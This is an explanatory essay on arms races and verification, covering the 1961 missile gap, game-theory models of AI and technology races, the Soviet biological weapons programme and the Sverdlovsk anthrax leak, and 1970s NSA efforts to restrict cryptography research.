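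*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies' new estimate, was issued on 21 September 1961 and has since been published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. It put the Soviet long-range force at 10 to 25 launchers. That was still too high, but the forecast for mid-1963 was accurate. Khrushchev had exaggerated the threat to the United States, but America's allies did face a large one. The agencies estimated that the Soviet Union also had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

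Four days later the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had promoted the claim of a missile gap, published the leaked main finding. The government did not declassify CORONA until 1995, so for decades citizens could not examine the evidence behind that finding.

### What the United States had decided to build

President Kennedy had already directed the Pentagon in January 1961 to accelerate both Polaris, a submarine-launched missile, and the missile programme as a whole (U.S. Naval Institute, 1961). Time's *Action in the E Ring* lists the additions that followed, including ten more Polaris submarines and 150 more Minuteman missiles, a new type that the Air Force would keep in underground silos. The navy would have 29 Polaris submarines by 1964, three years earlier than Eisenhower had planned.

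Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, already doubted that the missile gap existed. According to Time, in early February he casually told reporters that he did not think the United States was in any danger from it. The remark embarrassed an administration that had campaigned on closing the gap.

On 23 September, two days after the agencies revised their estimate, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* proposed increasing the number of US intercontinental and Polaris missiles from 122 in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. The plan included 900 Minuteman missiles in silos; the Air Force wanted 2,300. McNamara estimated that the Soviet Union had 25 to 50 launchers and expected it to have 200 to 400 missiles by mid-1964, but he planned to match the Soviet force even if the Air Force's forecast of about 850 proved right. He rejected a force large enough to disarm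 the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because it might provoke an arms race.

General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, thought even this plan too small and objected in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that cuts so far below the services' recommendations were not justified. Officials were still discussing an eventual 1,200 Minuteman missiles in December 1963, as *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9* records. The government settled on 1,000, and in a later budget memorandum to President Johnson, McNamara recommended keeping that number.

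### Secrecy, politics and service interests

In August 1960, the Army and Navy expected the Soviet Union to have 50 missiles in mid-1961, and the Air Force expected 200. The lower figure was about twelve times too high, and most of that error probably came from Soviet secrecy and Khrushchev's boasting. Secrecy cannot explain the fourfold difference between the services, because it was the same for every American agency. A large Soviet force would have strengthened the Air Force's case for more bombers and missiles, while the Army and Navy were competing with it for money. Parkinson and Potter note that the agencies attached 36 dissenting footnotes to the August 1960 estimate, and that these supported the short-term interests of the individual services.

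The split is only rough, because the Army and Navy had an interest in low numbers and a neutral analyst might have chosen a higher one. Before CORONA, the Air Force also argued, reasonably, that the Americans were failing to find missiles that existed. But it still estimated about 50 launchers in September 1961, when the evidence for that view had become much weaker.

American agencies also kept secrets from each other. The Air Force had its own long list of suspected missile sites and gave it to the committee reviewing the sites only after a formal request. Stoertz nevertheless wrote in his review that the agencies shared all their evidence.

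Defence planners wanted numbers even when the evidence could not support them. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates at the CIA, drafted a note explaining that the analysts would have preferred to give no deployment figures. They gave figures because the missile was too important to ignore. Politicians then publicly compared these figures with American plans, which the intelligence agencies had not done. Several of the senators who pressed the issue were Democrats with presidential ambitions, including Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson.

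The politics made the estimates harder to correct. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no gap, because analysts now looked at what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. The new method was better, but the change looked politically convenient. At a hostile Senate hearing a week later, Johnson demanded to know why Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, had changed the method.

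Secrecy and the early estimates help explain why Kennedy hurried in January 1961. They explain much less of the September plan, which called for a fifteenfold increase after the gap had disappeared. McNamara still had a reason to hedge, because satellites could show existing launchers but not what Soviet leaders would decide later. He noted that those decisions would depend partly on American ones.

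### A model in which knowledge adds danger

The missile gap suggests that better information calms a race, but in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), it can do the opposite. The paper is about teams competing to build the first powerful AI, but the model is intended for any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of $n$ teams has a random capability, with every value between 0 and $\mu$ equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's technology works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

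A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. If $e$ is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by skimping on safety.

Under three conditions, the authors look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

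With no information, teams know nobody's capability, including their own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and beating an equally safe rival is worth $se$ to it. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of $\varepsilon$ for nothing. The gain and the loss balance at

$$s=\frac{\mu}{en}$$

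With private information, each team knows only its own capability $x$. Weak teams take more risk, because they are unlikely to win otherwise:

$$s(x)=\frac{x}{en-e+1}$$

With public information, everyone knows every capability, and what matters is the leader's advantage $\Delta$ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety $s$, the second team must cut its own safety to $s-\Delta$. By staying behind, it can expect $(1-e)s$. Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as the leader keeps its safety down to

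$$s=\frac{\Delta}{e}$$

Safety cannot exceed 1, so a result above 1 in any of the three formulas means complete safety.

Suppose two teams are bitter rivals, with $e=1$ and $\mu=2$. With no information, both choose complete safety. With private information, each chooses a safety level equal to half its own capability. With public information, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead. The table gives the chance of disaster for two pairs of capabilities and the average over all possible pairs.

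| Capabilities | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.0 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| 1.8 and 0.6 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In the first pair of teams, the leader is ahead by only 0.5. If it knows this, it lowers its safety level to 0.5 to stay ahead, when it would otherwise have chosen 0.75. In the second pair, the lead is so large that the leader can take every precaution once it knows the other team's capability. Publishing capabilities therefore increases safety when the teams are far apart and reduces it when they are close.

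In this example, public information raises the average risk of disaster, and the proportional increase grows as capability becomes more important. For two teams with $e=1$ and $\mu$ of at least 2, the average risk is $4/(3\mu^2)$ with private information and $1/\mu-1/(3\mu^2)$ with public information. At $\mu=10$ these are about 1.3 and 9.7 percent. The risk falls faster with private information because disaster is then likely only if both teams are weak, and as $\mu$ rises this becomes rare more quickly than the two teams being close in capability, which is enough to make disaster likely with public information.

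The result can reverse when teams are less hostile. If $e$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 1, the risk is 56 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information. Adding a third bitter rival to the original example raises the risk under all three conditions, to 33, 50 and 53 percent. In every case ignorance is at least as safe as private information, because a team that does not know whether it is weak has less reason to gamble. But few governments could avoid knowing about their own weapons programmes, so the practical choice is between private and public information.

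### When disclosure lowers the risk

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add it. Two states choose their safety as before, and each state's performance $k$ is its capability minus its safety. State $i$ then beats state $j$ with probability

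$$\Pr(i\ \text{wins})=\frac{\exp(mk_i)}{\exp(mk_i)+\exp(mk_j)}$$

The parameter $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. If $m$ is 0, the result is a coin toss, and as $m$ grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one. A lead of 0.5 in performance wins 62 percent of the time when $m$ is 1 and 95 percent of the time when $m$ is 6.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety gives a better chance of winning. It also determines whether disclosure makes the race safer. In the paper's main example, with strong enmity and a moderate spread of capabilities, public information is safer than private information when $m$ is below 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, two states that know they are close gain little from cutting safety, so both become much more careful. States that know only their own capability adjust more slowly,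 and the weak ones keep taking risks.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that decisiveness is low early in a project and rises as scientists learn what works. When estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb still ranged from a pound to 44 tons, physicists published much of their work. By 1942 the American government could forecast roughly when it would have a bomb, and it put speed first. Growing enmity could also explain part of the change, because American physicists stopped publishing on fission while Germany was overrunning France.

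The authors use the missile gap as an example of a race with private information, in which the United States thought it was far behind and therefore took risks. They use the space race as an example of one with public information and a small gap, since Sputnik showed everyone what the Soviet Union could do. But the SS-6 that frightened American missile analysts was also the Soviet Union's main space rocket, and the American fears about missiles and space date from the same few months. These examples are weak evidence for the model if the same rocket can illustrate opposite conditions.

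They also suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous race by credibly sharing its capabilities. Proof that it had only four launchers would have removed the basis for the missile gap, but it would also have ended the political advantage Khrushchev was seeking and might have shown the Americans where to strike. The launchers had no protection against a nuclear attack, and secrecy was one of their few defences. The same trade-off between transparency and security had hindered the Baruch Plan.

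### What the models leave out

Some of the models' assumptions fit the missile gap well. The two sides were bitter rivals, each knew its own programme better than the other's, and the Americans hurried because they thought they were behind. But in both models the players start with a correct idea of how capable a rival is likely to be, and nobody can lie to them. The Americans started with a badly wrong idea, which Khrushchev reinforced, and they kept overestimating the Soviets for four years.

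The models' assumption of a single winner is another poor fit for the missile race. Both countries could have intercontinental missiles, and each kept buying them long after the first ones worked. In the models, disaster comes from an accident with the winner's technology, whereas the worst danger of the missile race was a nuclear war fought with both sides' weapons. Each model also treats a state as one player, so it cannot represent an Air Force and a Navy that interpreted the same evidence differently.

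The models are least accurate about what happened after CORONA satellite photographs showed that the United States was far ahead. They imply that a country that learns it has a large lead should be able to slow down. McNamara did ask for far fewer missiles than the services wanted, but the United States still built many hundreds more. By then, factories, budgets and political promises depended on the build-up.

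Players in these models don't choose what to disclose, although in reality they usually do. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models that choice for two AI laboratories. One laboratory finds proof that its technology is dangerous and can publish a warning. The warning helps others protect themselves, but it also gives the rival evidence that the laboratory has made progress, because advanced projects produce such findings more often. The rival may then speed up, even though it believes the warning. Laboratories with a valuable lead have the most to lose from this, so they stay silent more often.

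Over part of the range that Ding studies, paying laboratories more to publish warnings produces more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to speed up after each one. Voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk if a laboratory's only reason for giving them is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too. Ding assumes that outsiders can verify the warnings, but nobody could verify Khrushchev's claims in 1959, and they still led the United States to speed up.

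Many autonomous weapons are likely to arrive in small steps. An army can give a drone slightly more freedom to choose targets, try it in the field and change the software again the next month. No single update is likely to win a war, so decisiveness may be low at each step, in which case openness is the better policy under the later model. Secrecy would be better if one side expected a sudden breakthrough that the other could not match. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to measure, so it is difficult for a government to know which policy applies.

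When both sides field a weapon, either can cause an accident. In one version of their model, Emery-Xu and colleagues count the loser's precautions towards overall safety as well as the winner's. Each side then bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so it takes fewer. When neither side knows either side's capabilities and enmity is 0.9, sharing responsibility equally reduces each side's precautions by 45 percent, unless the sides would otherwise have chosen complete safety.

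A race in steps also gives competitors repeated chances to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that decide at each step whether to push a dangerous technology further. In one version, the danger continues even after they stop, and the firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it already is, so a severe but constant danger does not stop them. Armies could behave the same way if each software update added only a little to a risk they already lived with. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology, reaches a more hopeful result. If the rivalry is moderate, a state that has fallen behind does not use the risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

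All these models start with a race already under way, so they cannot show whether two countries are racing. Whether the United States and China are in a race over AI is disputed. The Americans had the same difficulty in 1960, when they could count Soviet test launches but could not tell whether the Soviet Union was racing them to build the missiles.

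## The Soviet biological weapons programme

Satellite cameras ended the missile gap because they could photograph launchers. They were much less useful for detecting biological weapons, which spread bacteria, viruses or toxins to cause disease. From above, a plant that grows anthrax bacteria for bombs can look like one that makes vaccines. In the 1970s and 1980s the Soviet Union used this resemblance to hide the largest biological weapons programme ever built, although it was party to a treaty that banned such weapons.

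### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of kinds or in amounts that have no peaceful or protective purpose. They also give up equipment for using such agents or toxins in war. Because the ban depends on purpose, a government may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not list forbidden microbes, set numerical limits on amounts or expressly ban research.

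The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) calls the convention "a gentleman’s agreement with diplomatic trappings". The Soviet government had long refused to admit foreign inspectors. Western governments did not insist, because they doubted that inspectors could find a small programme and thought the weapons too unreliable to matter much in war. President Nixon had already ended the American programme in November 1969, so the United States gave up little by signing a treaty it could not verify.

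### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union expanded its programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, had persuaded the government that new genetic methods could produce better weapons. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for developing drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat did make some medical products, which helped its cover. New scientists at its institutes were first told that their research would be civilian. Those who needed to know more were told it was for defence against biological attack, and only some learned that it was for weapons.

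Much of what outsiders know about Biopreparat comes from people who worked there. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed more than 30,000 people at about 40 sites, and that the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed about twice as many. Its scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and bred bacteria that resisted antibiotics. Alibek had run a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in under a year if war came. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), confirm the outline of Alibek's account but doubt some of his more dramatic claims.

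Many Soviet officials believed that the United States was cheating too and that Nixon's announcement was a trick. Alibek recalled believing this for most of his career in the programme. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, reported in 2000 that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. If so, the deception may have encouraged the belief and strengthened the Soviet case for biological weapons. The programme also had support from biologists, because military money helped them rebuild genetics, which Soviet ideology had suppressed for decades.

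The lack of inspections therefore hurt the United States, which could not prove Soviet violations of the convention or its own compliance.

### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the south of Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg, began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed privately bought meat from infected animals. Rumours of an accident at a military laboratory reached the Russian émigré press within months, and in March 1980 the US government publicly asked for an explanation. American intelligence suspected Compound 19, a military site in the city, but no American could go there to investigate.

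The meat story was plausible, since anthrax was common among livestock in the region and people can catch it from meat. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to present it, reporting 96 cases and 64 deaths. They convinced several American scientists that it could be true, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon's government to give up biological weapons.

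Autopsies in Sverdlovsk contradicted the official story that the victims had eaten tainted meat. Swallowed anthrax mainly damages the gut, while inhaled anthrax damages the lymph nodes in the chest. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept notes and tissue samples from 42 autopsies even though the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. In 1993 they reported that all 42 bodies showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax.

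Meselson and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, established where the bacteria had come from. They visited the city in June 1992 and August 1993. They started with an official list of the dead, compiled so the state could compensate the families, and checked it against gravestones and surviving hospital records. They then asked survivors and relatives where each patient had lived and worked. They identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

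Most of the patients lived or spent their days in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Sheep and cattle had died in villages along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on Monday 2 April, two days before the first patients fell ill. Contaminated meat would not have left such a pattern. The researchers concluded that a cloud of anthrax spores had escaped from the compound, and they estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and nearly a gram.

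The study established where the spores came from but not what the laboratory was doing with them, since a laboratory testing vaccines could have had a similar accident. Alibek later wrote that workers drying anthrax for weapons had left a filter off an exhaust pipe, but his account was second-hand. Proving the leak took about 14 years and depended on the collapse of the Soviet state.

### A defector, visits and an admission

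Vladimir Pasechnik ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad that worked on turning microbes into usable weapons. In October 1989, on a business trip to France, he defected to Britain. He described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had imagined and explained how its civilian cover worked. President Bush and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it privately but said nothing in public because they did not want to weaken him or endanger talks on other weapons.

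In January 1991 British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites, using Pasechnik's account to decide where to go and what to ask. Their hosts had cleaned the equipment and rehearsed their answers, and Alibek helped to organise the concealment. At Obolensk, near Moscow, the visitors found a chamber with marks that suggested explosive tests. At Koltsovo in Siberia a scientist mentioned work on smallpox virus, which officials then denied. The visitors left convinced that the programme was for weapons, but their hosts could dispute each piece of evidence.

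Soviet experts, including Alibek, visited four American sites that December. Alibek left convinced that the United States had no offensive programme, but others in the delegation still wanted to report that it did.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, banned the programme in April 1992. The next month he told a Russian newspaper that the military had caused the 1979 outbreak in Sverdlovsk, where he had been the Communist Party chief at the time. Russia also declared to the other members of the convention that it had inherited an offensive programme. In September 1992 it agreed with Britain and the United States on further visits, but these ended within a few years because the three countries could not agree on access to military sites. Foreign inspectors never entered Russia's main military biological laboratories, and Russian officials later went back to denying that the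 Soviet Union had broken the convention.

### The protocol that failed and the talks of 2026

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol, an additional agreement on verification. The 2001 draft required them to declare certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors would visit a random selection of these and could investigate a suspected violation if a member asked.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats while exposing American defence research and companies' trade secrets. The drug industry had lobbied against the visits. In September *The New York Times* revealed that the defence research included a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, built by the CIA, and a small germ factory, which the Pentagon had assembled from commercial equipment to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered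 both projects legal, but foreign inspectors might well have disagreed.

Verification returned to the agenda only in 2022, when members created a working group to strengthen the convention. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report by the end of August 2026. They were still arguing over whether verification measures could be legally binding, a point raised by the United States, and over what a proposed follow-up group should discuss. The working group decides by consensus, so other disputes could also block the whole report. One of these is over exports. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a split between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse sales.

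The group's last session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, and its report is due to go to a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the delegates that the convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Agreeing on the report would mainly commit the members to more talks about verification.

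President Trump surprised diplomats in September 2025 by promising an American-led effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* records that the United States then invited other countries to join. Fluegel found specialists divided on how useful AI would be, but none expected it to solve the problem alone. AI might help analysts search public data for signs of a hidden programme, but it would not give inspectors the right to enter a laboratory.

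### Does inspection reveal too much?

Coe and Vaynman would expect states to find it hard to agree on a verification system for biological weapons because of the trade-off between transparency and security. They start from the premise that an arms race is wasteful, so both sides would gain from a deal that produced the same balance of power at lower cost. Fear of cheating alone cannot explain why such deals are rare, because a state can let others inspect it to confirm that it is not cheating.

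In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. A deal saves the two of them a total of $S$, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward for compliance. In each period, secret arming costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If it fails, the watcher still detects the attempt with probability $\tau$. A success leaves the arming state better off by $G$ than if the deal had collapsed. The factor $\delta$, a little below 1, discounts whatever happens a period later. Without inspections, a deal can deter cheating if

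$$\delta[\lambda+\tau(1-\lambda)]S \ge \delta\lambda G-k$$

The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what the cheat can expect to gain. Suppose $\delta=0.9$, $\lambda=0.5$, $k=0.1$, $S=3$ and $G=5$. The watcher then needs at least a 59 percent chance of detecting a failed attempt. If the weapon is slightly more valuable, with $G=6$, the required chance rises to 93 percent.

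Spies and satellites may not provide enough information, and inspections can fill the gap only up to a point. If inspectors get too much access, the monitoring state gains more by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement.

Coe and Vaynman draw evidence from Iraq, which hid most of its biological weapons programme from UN inspectors after the 1991 Gulf War. Outsiders discovered the programme only after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Iraq had suspended its banned programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to have overthrown, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams. Searching Saddam's palaces could have shown that they held no weapons, but it would also have shown how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and this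 contributed to the war in 2003.

The Soviet biological programme is weaker evidence for the argument than it first appears, because the Soviet Union was hiding the violation itself, while the trade-off explains why a state that is complying with a treaty might refuse inspectors. The American rejection of the draft protocol in 2001 fits better, since the government complained that the protocol would reveal too much and still catch too few violators. Yet Britain and other European countries with large drug industries were ready to accept the draft. Either they had fewer secrets to protect, or the Bush administration's dislike of such treaties also mattered.

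The convention's existence is also hard to explain with the theory. Outsiders could not monitor biological weapons well enough to deter cheating, so the model predicts no deal, yet SIPRI counts 190 members. This is partly because the model assumes a state that would arm without a deal, and most members probably never wanted these weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts more weight on whether states want a weapon at all. It finds that many successful bans cover weapons of modest military value, and that some work without formal verification. CBW Events credits the convention with helping to keep biological weapons from spreading widely, but the convention did not restrain the Soviet Union, the power that wanted them most.

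### The missile inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows that rivals can sometimes avoid the trade-off. It eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many were on mobile launchers that satellites could easily miss, so each side needed inspectors on the other's territory.

In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept the proposal either, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology. The negotiators then limited inspectors to watching one missile factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control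 to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe another device, which measured neutrons from the warheads to tell the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside.

The change came partly from better instruments. Soviet leaders also concluded that their generals were using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence, so inspections would embarrass the military more than weaken it. This makes the theory harder to test. If leaders can decide that a trade-off that seemed severe is mild, a researcher who knows they signed an agreement may be tempted to infer from the signing that the trade-off was mild. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by using records of what officials thought during the negotiations.

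The inspections ended after 13 years, as scheduled in the treaty, and the two sides went back to relying on intelligence. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile and left the treaty in 2019.

Gorbachev's government accepted foreign inspectors at a missile factory while it was still expanding Biopreparat, so the general secrecy of Soviet society cannot explain why it kept its biological weapons programme hidden.

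### Does the technology decide?

Vaynman and Volpe would look to the technology for an explanation. They expect agreements to be rarest where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. The difficulty of telling them apart depends on what the equipment looks like, how people make it, where they keep it and how fast they can convert it.

Five of the technologies they surveyed had both problems for at least part of their history: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, later space technology and biotechnology since 1953. They count only one agreement among these five, the Biological Weapons Convention, and regard its lack of verification as support for the theory. Biopreparat shows how hard it can be to tell military work from civilian. Its microbes were invisible, its fermenters could also make medicines, and factories like Stepnogorsk did not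 have to make weapons until a war began. Software in weapons is even harder to inspect than a programme like this.

The argument about wide use fits the 1972 negotiations less well. Vaynman and Volpe treat biotechnology as widely embedded from 1953, when modern molecular biology began, but scientists developed practical genetic engineering only in the 1970s. The 1972 negotiators faced a much smaller industry and still agreed to a treaty without inspections.

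Experts who visit a site may be able to recognise a weapons programme, as the visitors of 1991 did despite their hosts' preparations. Supporters of the 2001 protocol could argue that regular visits would have forced Biopreparat to explain its oversized plants year after year. Such visits might have produced well-founded suspicion, though probably not proof.

Chemical weapons are the hardest comparison for the theory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has a permanent inspectorate that visits both weapons sites and civilian factories. Chemical plants are as common as biological ones, and many can make either pesticides or ingredients for nerve agents. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the inspections to the narrow military role of chemical weapons, which left few other military secrets for inspectors to see. But they describe biological agents as equally confined to specialised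 units, so this cannot explain the difference between the two cases.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention found ways to limit what inspectors learn. Under a procedure called managed access, a factory's operators can cover sensitive equipment, lock away papers and offer other evidence of compliance. By July 2023 inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013, kept part of its arsenal and used sarin again in 2017. Members can also demand a surprise inspection of a suspected site, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

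Quantity may explain more of the difference than either of Vaynman and Volpe's two features. An army needs many tonnes of nerve agent to use it in a war, and inspectors can count and weigh the containers. A biological programme can keep its starting cultures in a freezer and grow the rest when it needs them. Inspectors would depend heavily on an insider like Pasechnik to tell them where to look for those cultures. Some proposals for verifying agreements on advanced AI also rely on insiders.

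## Cryptography and the limits on publishing research

In the 1970s, university researchers in cryptography, the science of making and breaking codes, independently discovered a method that British intelligence had kept secret. American officials then tried to limit what such researchers could publish.

### One discovery, made twice

*Non-secret encryption* explains that until the 1970s, ciphers relied on a secret key that the sender and receiver shared. Armies had to deliver keys to every unit in advance and stop the enemy from copying them. Two strangers could not write to each other securely until they found a safe way to exchange a key.

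In public-key cryptography the receiver has two keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key will decrypt it. This requires a trapdoor function, a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse without an extra piece of information. In RSA, the best-known system, that information is a pair of prime numbers, $p$ and $q$. The receiver publishes their product $n$ and a number $e$. A sender turns the message $m$ into the coded message $c$, and the receiver recovers it with a private number $d$:

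$$c = m^e \bmod n \qquad\qquad m = c^d \bmod n$$

Here "mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$. If $p=3$ and $q=11$, then $n=33$, and $e=3$ and $d=7$ will work. The message 4 is encrypted as 31, because $4^3$ is 64, which leaves a remainder of 31. Decrypting it gives back 4, because $31^7$ leaves a remainder of 4. Working out $d$ requires $p$ and $q$. Anyone can factor 33, but factoring the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long is extremely hard.

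James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible in principle. Part of the idea came from an anonymous wartime report by an American telephone laboratory, which suggested that the person receiving a call could hide the caller's voice by adding noise to the line and then subtracting it. Ellis had no mathematical function that would make the encryption work, but Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician at the agency, found one in 1973, a variant of RSA. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear. GCHQ kept all of this work secret.

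Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford University published the idea of a public key in 1976, along with the method of key agreement that Williamson had found. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology devised RSA in 1977. None of the five knew about the British work. GCHQ admitted to it only in December 1997, when it published the first of six papers dating from 1970 to 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Cocks gave a public talk on 18 December, according to MDWiki's *James H. Ellis*. Ellis had died the month before. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery in parallel.

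The two groups made slightly different discoveries. Schneier points out in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the British never thought of digital signatures, which prove who wrote a message. He thinks that people securing a military did not run into the problems of business and private life. He also says that the British did not see their method as a solution to key management. This claim is more doubtful because, according to other histories, Ellis was working on the problem of delivering keys.

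### The NSA and the universities

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), warning that publishing articles on encryption could violate American arms export law. The IEEE had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium that included cryptography. Meyer gave only his home address, but he worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt at suppression and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own.

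The symposium went ahead. Hellman recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, he read out his students' papers while they stood silently beside him. The government took no action, but according to an internal NSA history declassified in 2009, the agency had regarded Diffie and Hellman's technique as classified, although it accepted that they had found it without access to secrets.

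A 1951 law did allow the government to order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. About six months later, the Patent Office told him he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how it worked. The office gave no reason and did not mention any right of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell.

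The Patent Office told the Seattle group that the Army was responsible for the secrecy order, but Reason's *Data Privacy* reports that government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the order had come from the NSA. The inventors took their story to the journal *Science*, which published it in September 1978, and the government lifted the order in October. It had already withdrawn Davida's order in June after protests.

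The NSA then tried to influence research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, had agreed in 1977 to send the NSA cryptography proposals for comment, but reserved the right to ignore unexplained objections. In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and invited both to seek NSA funding instead. The NSF funded them anyway, but required Adleman to show it any results that might need classification and to wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to these terms, partly because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts, and it negotiated different wording for Rivest.

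In 1981 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators that included the NSA's chief lawyer recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would explain any objections as far as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to take part or comply. The group had considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary. Davida, also a member, dissented. He argued that basic research was hard to separate from knowledge that applied directly to real systems, and that a voluntary scheme could lead to a compulsory one.

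By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found problems with two, which it resolved with their authors. The NSA's review resembled Gregory Breit's review of fission papers in 1940, but it took place in peacetime, and the agency could not explain most of its fears without revealing secrets. It also worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

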